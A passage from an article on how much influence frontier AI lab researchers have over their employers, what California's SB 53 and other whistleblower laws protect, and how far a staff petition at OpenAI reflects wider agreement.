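Researchers have power over their employers because labs can't build better models without specialists, who are in very short supply. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. Researchers who have earned millions can also afford to resign, and favourable vesting terms reduce what they forfeit. Most labs let staff post on X with few restrictions, so a researcher with a public following can embarrass an employer in front of customers and politicians within an hour.

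Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, has said that worried staff often feel powerless as individuals, but researchers may still have a lot of influence as a group. If one of 200 pretraining researchers leaves, the others can do the work and the training run may start a few days late, but if 100 leave together, it may not start at all. Each therefore has good reason to think that resigning alone would achieve nothing. OpenAI's staff overcame this problem in November 2023 because nearly everyone signed a letter threatening to resign within days and Microsoft offered them a place to go together. No employer could easily offer the same to staff who wanted the whole industry to slow down.

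Labs employ safety researchers to worry about risks, but other staff are better placed to slow a lab down. A pretraining researcher like Coxon can delay the next model by leaving. If a safety researcher leaves, the model might come out sooner because fewer people would object to it, unless the company's own rules require tests that nobody else can run. Safety researchers' influence depends more on the company's reputation, because a public resignation makes customers, regulators and prospective recruits doubt the company. The three dismissals suggest that OpenAI was willing to accept some damage to its reputation.

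Most engineers have much less leverage than the researchers in these cases. An engineer who maintains billing software is easier to replace, and one on a work visa has more to lose from a dismissal. Junior staff have little savings or public following. In the earlier fieldwork, such circumstances also affected whether engineers felt able to object.

### What whistleblower law covers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and protects whistleblowers at companies that train frontier models. The protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

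The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

Companies cannot punish an employee for making such a report or use a contract to prevent one, so a confidentiality agreement can't stop a safety tester from going to the attorney general. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have punished the employee anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who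 uses it.

The law leaves out many people and many kinds of harm. A product engineer who notices a danger by chance may not count as responsible for assessing it. A chatbot that harms vulnerable teenagers one at a time, as the Raines allege of ChatGPT, would probably not meet the threshold for a catastrophic risk. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, the public on X, or an outside evaluator, so it would not have protected Coxon's posts, or Korbak's conversations with METR if those were the reason for his dismissal.

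An older California law fills part of this gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to a government agency or a supervisor. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the older law would probably also protect a product engineer who reported a breach of a framework. But many of the concerns in the 2024 letter would fall outside both laws, since a company can take a serious risk without breaking a rule or coming close to a catastrophe.

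No general federal law protects whistleblowers in private companies. Staff at companies with publicly traded shares have some protection if they report securities fraud, which might now help an Anthropic employee who thought the company was misleading investors about its models' safety. In May 2025, senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect employees and contractors who report serious dangers to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. People who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double back pay. Congress does not seem to have passed the bill.

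### How many staff agree

At least 1,171 people signed the petition, and 394 of them worked at OpenAI, according to Korbak and colleagues. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees that July, so roughly 9% of them signed. The share who agreed with the petition is unknown and may be higher, because people who agree may not sign if they are busy, cautious or unaware of it. If half of those who agreed signed, the share who agreed would be about 18%. If only one in five did, it would be about 44%. The 4,500 employees also include sales staff and lawyers, and the share among researchers could be much higher.

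Employees who sign a letter may not all agree with it. More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, but some may have done so to protect their shares or to avoid standing out. Signatures also don't show how strongly people agree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that people must coordinate to slow down to survive, while another signer may have just thought the tools sounded useful.

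Resignations are even harder to count. Most people who leave give no public reason, and those who object most strongly may never have joined. An outside body could get a better estimate from an anonymous survey of all technical staff, if most of them answered, but no frontier lab appears to have published one.
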